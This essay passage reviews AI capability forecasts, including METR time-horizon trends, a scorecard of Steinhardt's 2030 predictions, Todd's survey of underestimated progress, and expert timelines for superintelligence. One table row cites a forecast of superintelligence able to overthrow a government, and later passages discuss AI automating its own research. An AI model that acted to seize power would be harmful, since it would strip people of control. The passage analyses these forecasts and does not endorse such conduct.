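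Forecasts based on what drives the growth have not been reliable either. Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The argument was sensible, since a small budget can grow much faster than a large one. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now takes up most of the compute used in training. But in November Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, though the slowdown may yet come in 2027.

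80,000 Hours argues that progress stays steady because researchers look for a new method when an old one starts to run out. When growth in pretraining slowed, researchers turned to reinforcement learning. A series of S-shaped curves can look like one exponential, but only while new methods keep arriving. In the same article, 80,000 Hours expects physical limits around 2030. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip production, so their share can double only once more. After that, the supply can grow only as fast as companies build new factories.

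If the trend in horizons holds, the starting level matters less than the growth rate. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which is 22 months at the current rate but 43 months at the seven-month doubling time from before 2024. If METR's tasks overstate how well models do real work, and the true horizon is only a tenth as long, reaching 2,000 hours would take just 12 months more at the current rate, provided that performance on real work improves equally fast.

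### Steinhardt's predictions scored

Steinhardt's forecasts are for 2030, which is still more than three years away. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so about half the outcomes should fall outside them.

| Forecast for 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Far surpassed |
| Superhuman at coding | Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks |
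| Writes 5 times as fast as people think (range 0.5 to 20) | About 12 times, at 100 tokens a second |
| Trained on unfamiliar data such as molecular structures and network traffic | Specialised models exist; companies don't disclose what their general models train on |
| At least a million copies learning in parallel | Developers normally keep the weights fixed after release |
| Runs for several human-equivalent days without a reset | Horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, but about 3 hours at 80% |

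His reasons hold up best for mathematics. He argued that it requires only thinking and writing, that we can tell when someone has proved a theorem, and that evolution never adapted people to it. The first two reasons largely explain why reinforcement learning worked so well in mathematics. If anything, he was too cautious, giving only a 50% chance that the 2030 model would beat the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego, on five theorems from a combinatorics journal. His forecast for coding rested mostly on how quickly benchmark scores were rising, and they kept rising quickly.

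A critic who posts as xuan objected at the time that transformers learn shortcuts instead of general methods, and that more data and compute wouldn't fix this. Xuan doubted that models would become superhuman, which was wrong about mathematics. But xuan also said that the forecast should not rest on scaling if the gains would come from better algorithms. That was a fair point, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Xuan also doubted that multimodal training would make models much more capable overall. That doubt has held up well so far, because training on images has helped little with text in published experiments.

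Steinhardt's figure of five times human speed was reasonable, but his argument for it now looks weak. He thought users would gain little from anything faster. Models now write long chains of thought before they answer, so users have good reason to want more speed.

Both of his reasons to expect unfamiliar modalities are now somewhat weaker. Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage of text, because a model can attempt thousands of problems and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. Industries may still pay for a model that can discuss proteins, but a company can get much of the benefit by connecting a language model to a specialised one, as Goodfire did with Evo 2.

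The forecast about working for several days, which he called a very rough guess, is the hardest to score. A horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, but it measures how hard a task is rather than how long a model can keep going. The forecast looks far too low if judged by running time, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the AIs that solved a Millennium Prize problem thought for the equivalent of about a thousand years. But those were many agents working together, and on OpenAI's own research tasks its agents still fail more often than not after a few hours' worth of work. One commenter on the forecast predicted that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would soon manage weeks, months and more. No public model is that reliable yet, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

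The predictions that came true early, in mathematics and coding, depended little on new senses or on copies pooling what they learn, while those that did depend on them have not yet come true. Steinhardt's good record therefore supports the general expectation of rapid progress more than it supports the argument from the four advantages.

### The wider record

Most people underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

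Todd's survey includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The largest error in the survey was the median estimate of over 1,000 published AI researchers. In December 2024 they expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

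He traces much of his error to how he handled the speed-up in progress in 2024. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend. That is normally good practice, because unusual runs tend to end. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

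Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but that forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025.

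Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now. People did underestimate how well it would score on tests.

### What experts expect now

Current forecasts still differ by more than a decade, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | A one in three chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
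| Dario Amodei (February 2026) | About even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, and 90% within ten |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation in 2040 (median) |

Christiano's figure comes from a summary by Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that summary. The figure assumes that nobody slows AI development down. Patel reports the views of Kokotajlo and Erdil from their November debate. Amodei's main doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

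Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Part of his evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

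In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips for experiments is evidence against the idea that such shortages prevent any acceleration from the outset, though they could still stop it later.

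Patel and Kokotajlo both expect superintelligence to come indirectly, through automated AI research, so their short timelines don't imply that longer context or new modalities would be enough by themselves.

### Forecasting something with no past case

Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it looks, because the successes of the past 18 months are not independent. Someone who always guesses high would have beaten most forecasters on mathematics, programming, time horizons and company revenue, all because of one burst of progress. Those four correct forecasts would be little more evidence of good judgment than one. Telling good judgment from optimism will require a period in which some trends slow down and others don't.

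The measurements also stop being useful near the level where they would matter most. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, and time horizons depend on how long people take to do a task, which can't be measured for problems people can't solve. Nor will anyone pay 20,000 experts to work for ten years just to set a human baseline. Lewis would add that even a long run of rising scores only puts models in order, so it can't show how far the latest model is from any threshold above human level.

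Past errors in inferring real-world ability from test scores don't suggest a simple correction either. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. At work, the gap between test scores and usefulness has been large, and Patel still can't hand over his video editing to AI. Superintelligence has to cover nearly every field, so a forecast of it depends most on the fields where good test scores have been the worst guide to usefulness.

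The record justifies taking seriously forecasts of rapid progress on tasks whose results can be checked, which include much of AI research. For other tasks, Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be a better test than another mathematics benchmark. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a store with many thousands of them, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A model that beat the games without having trained on them would have to learn unfamiliar rules as it played, which is much closer to what Patel's editors do in their first six months than solving mathematics problems is.
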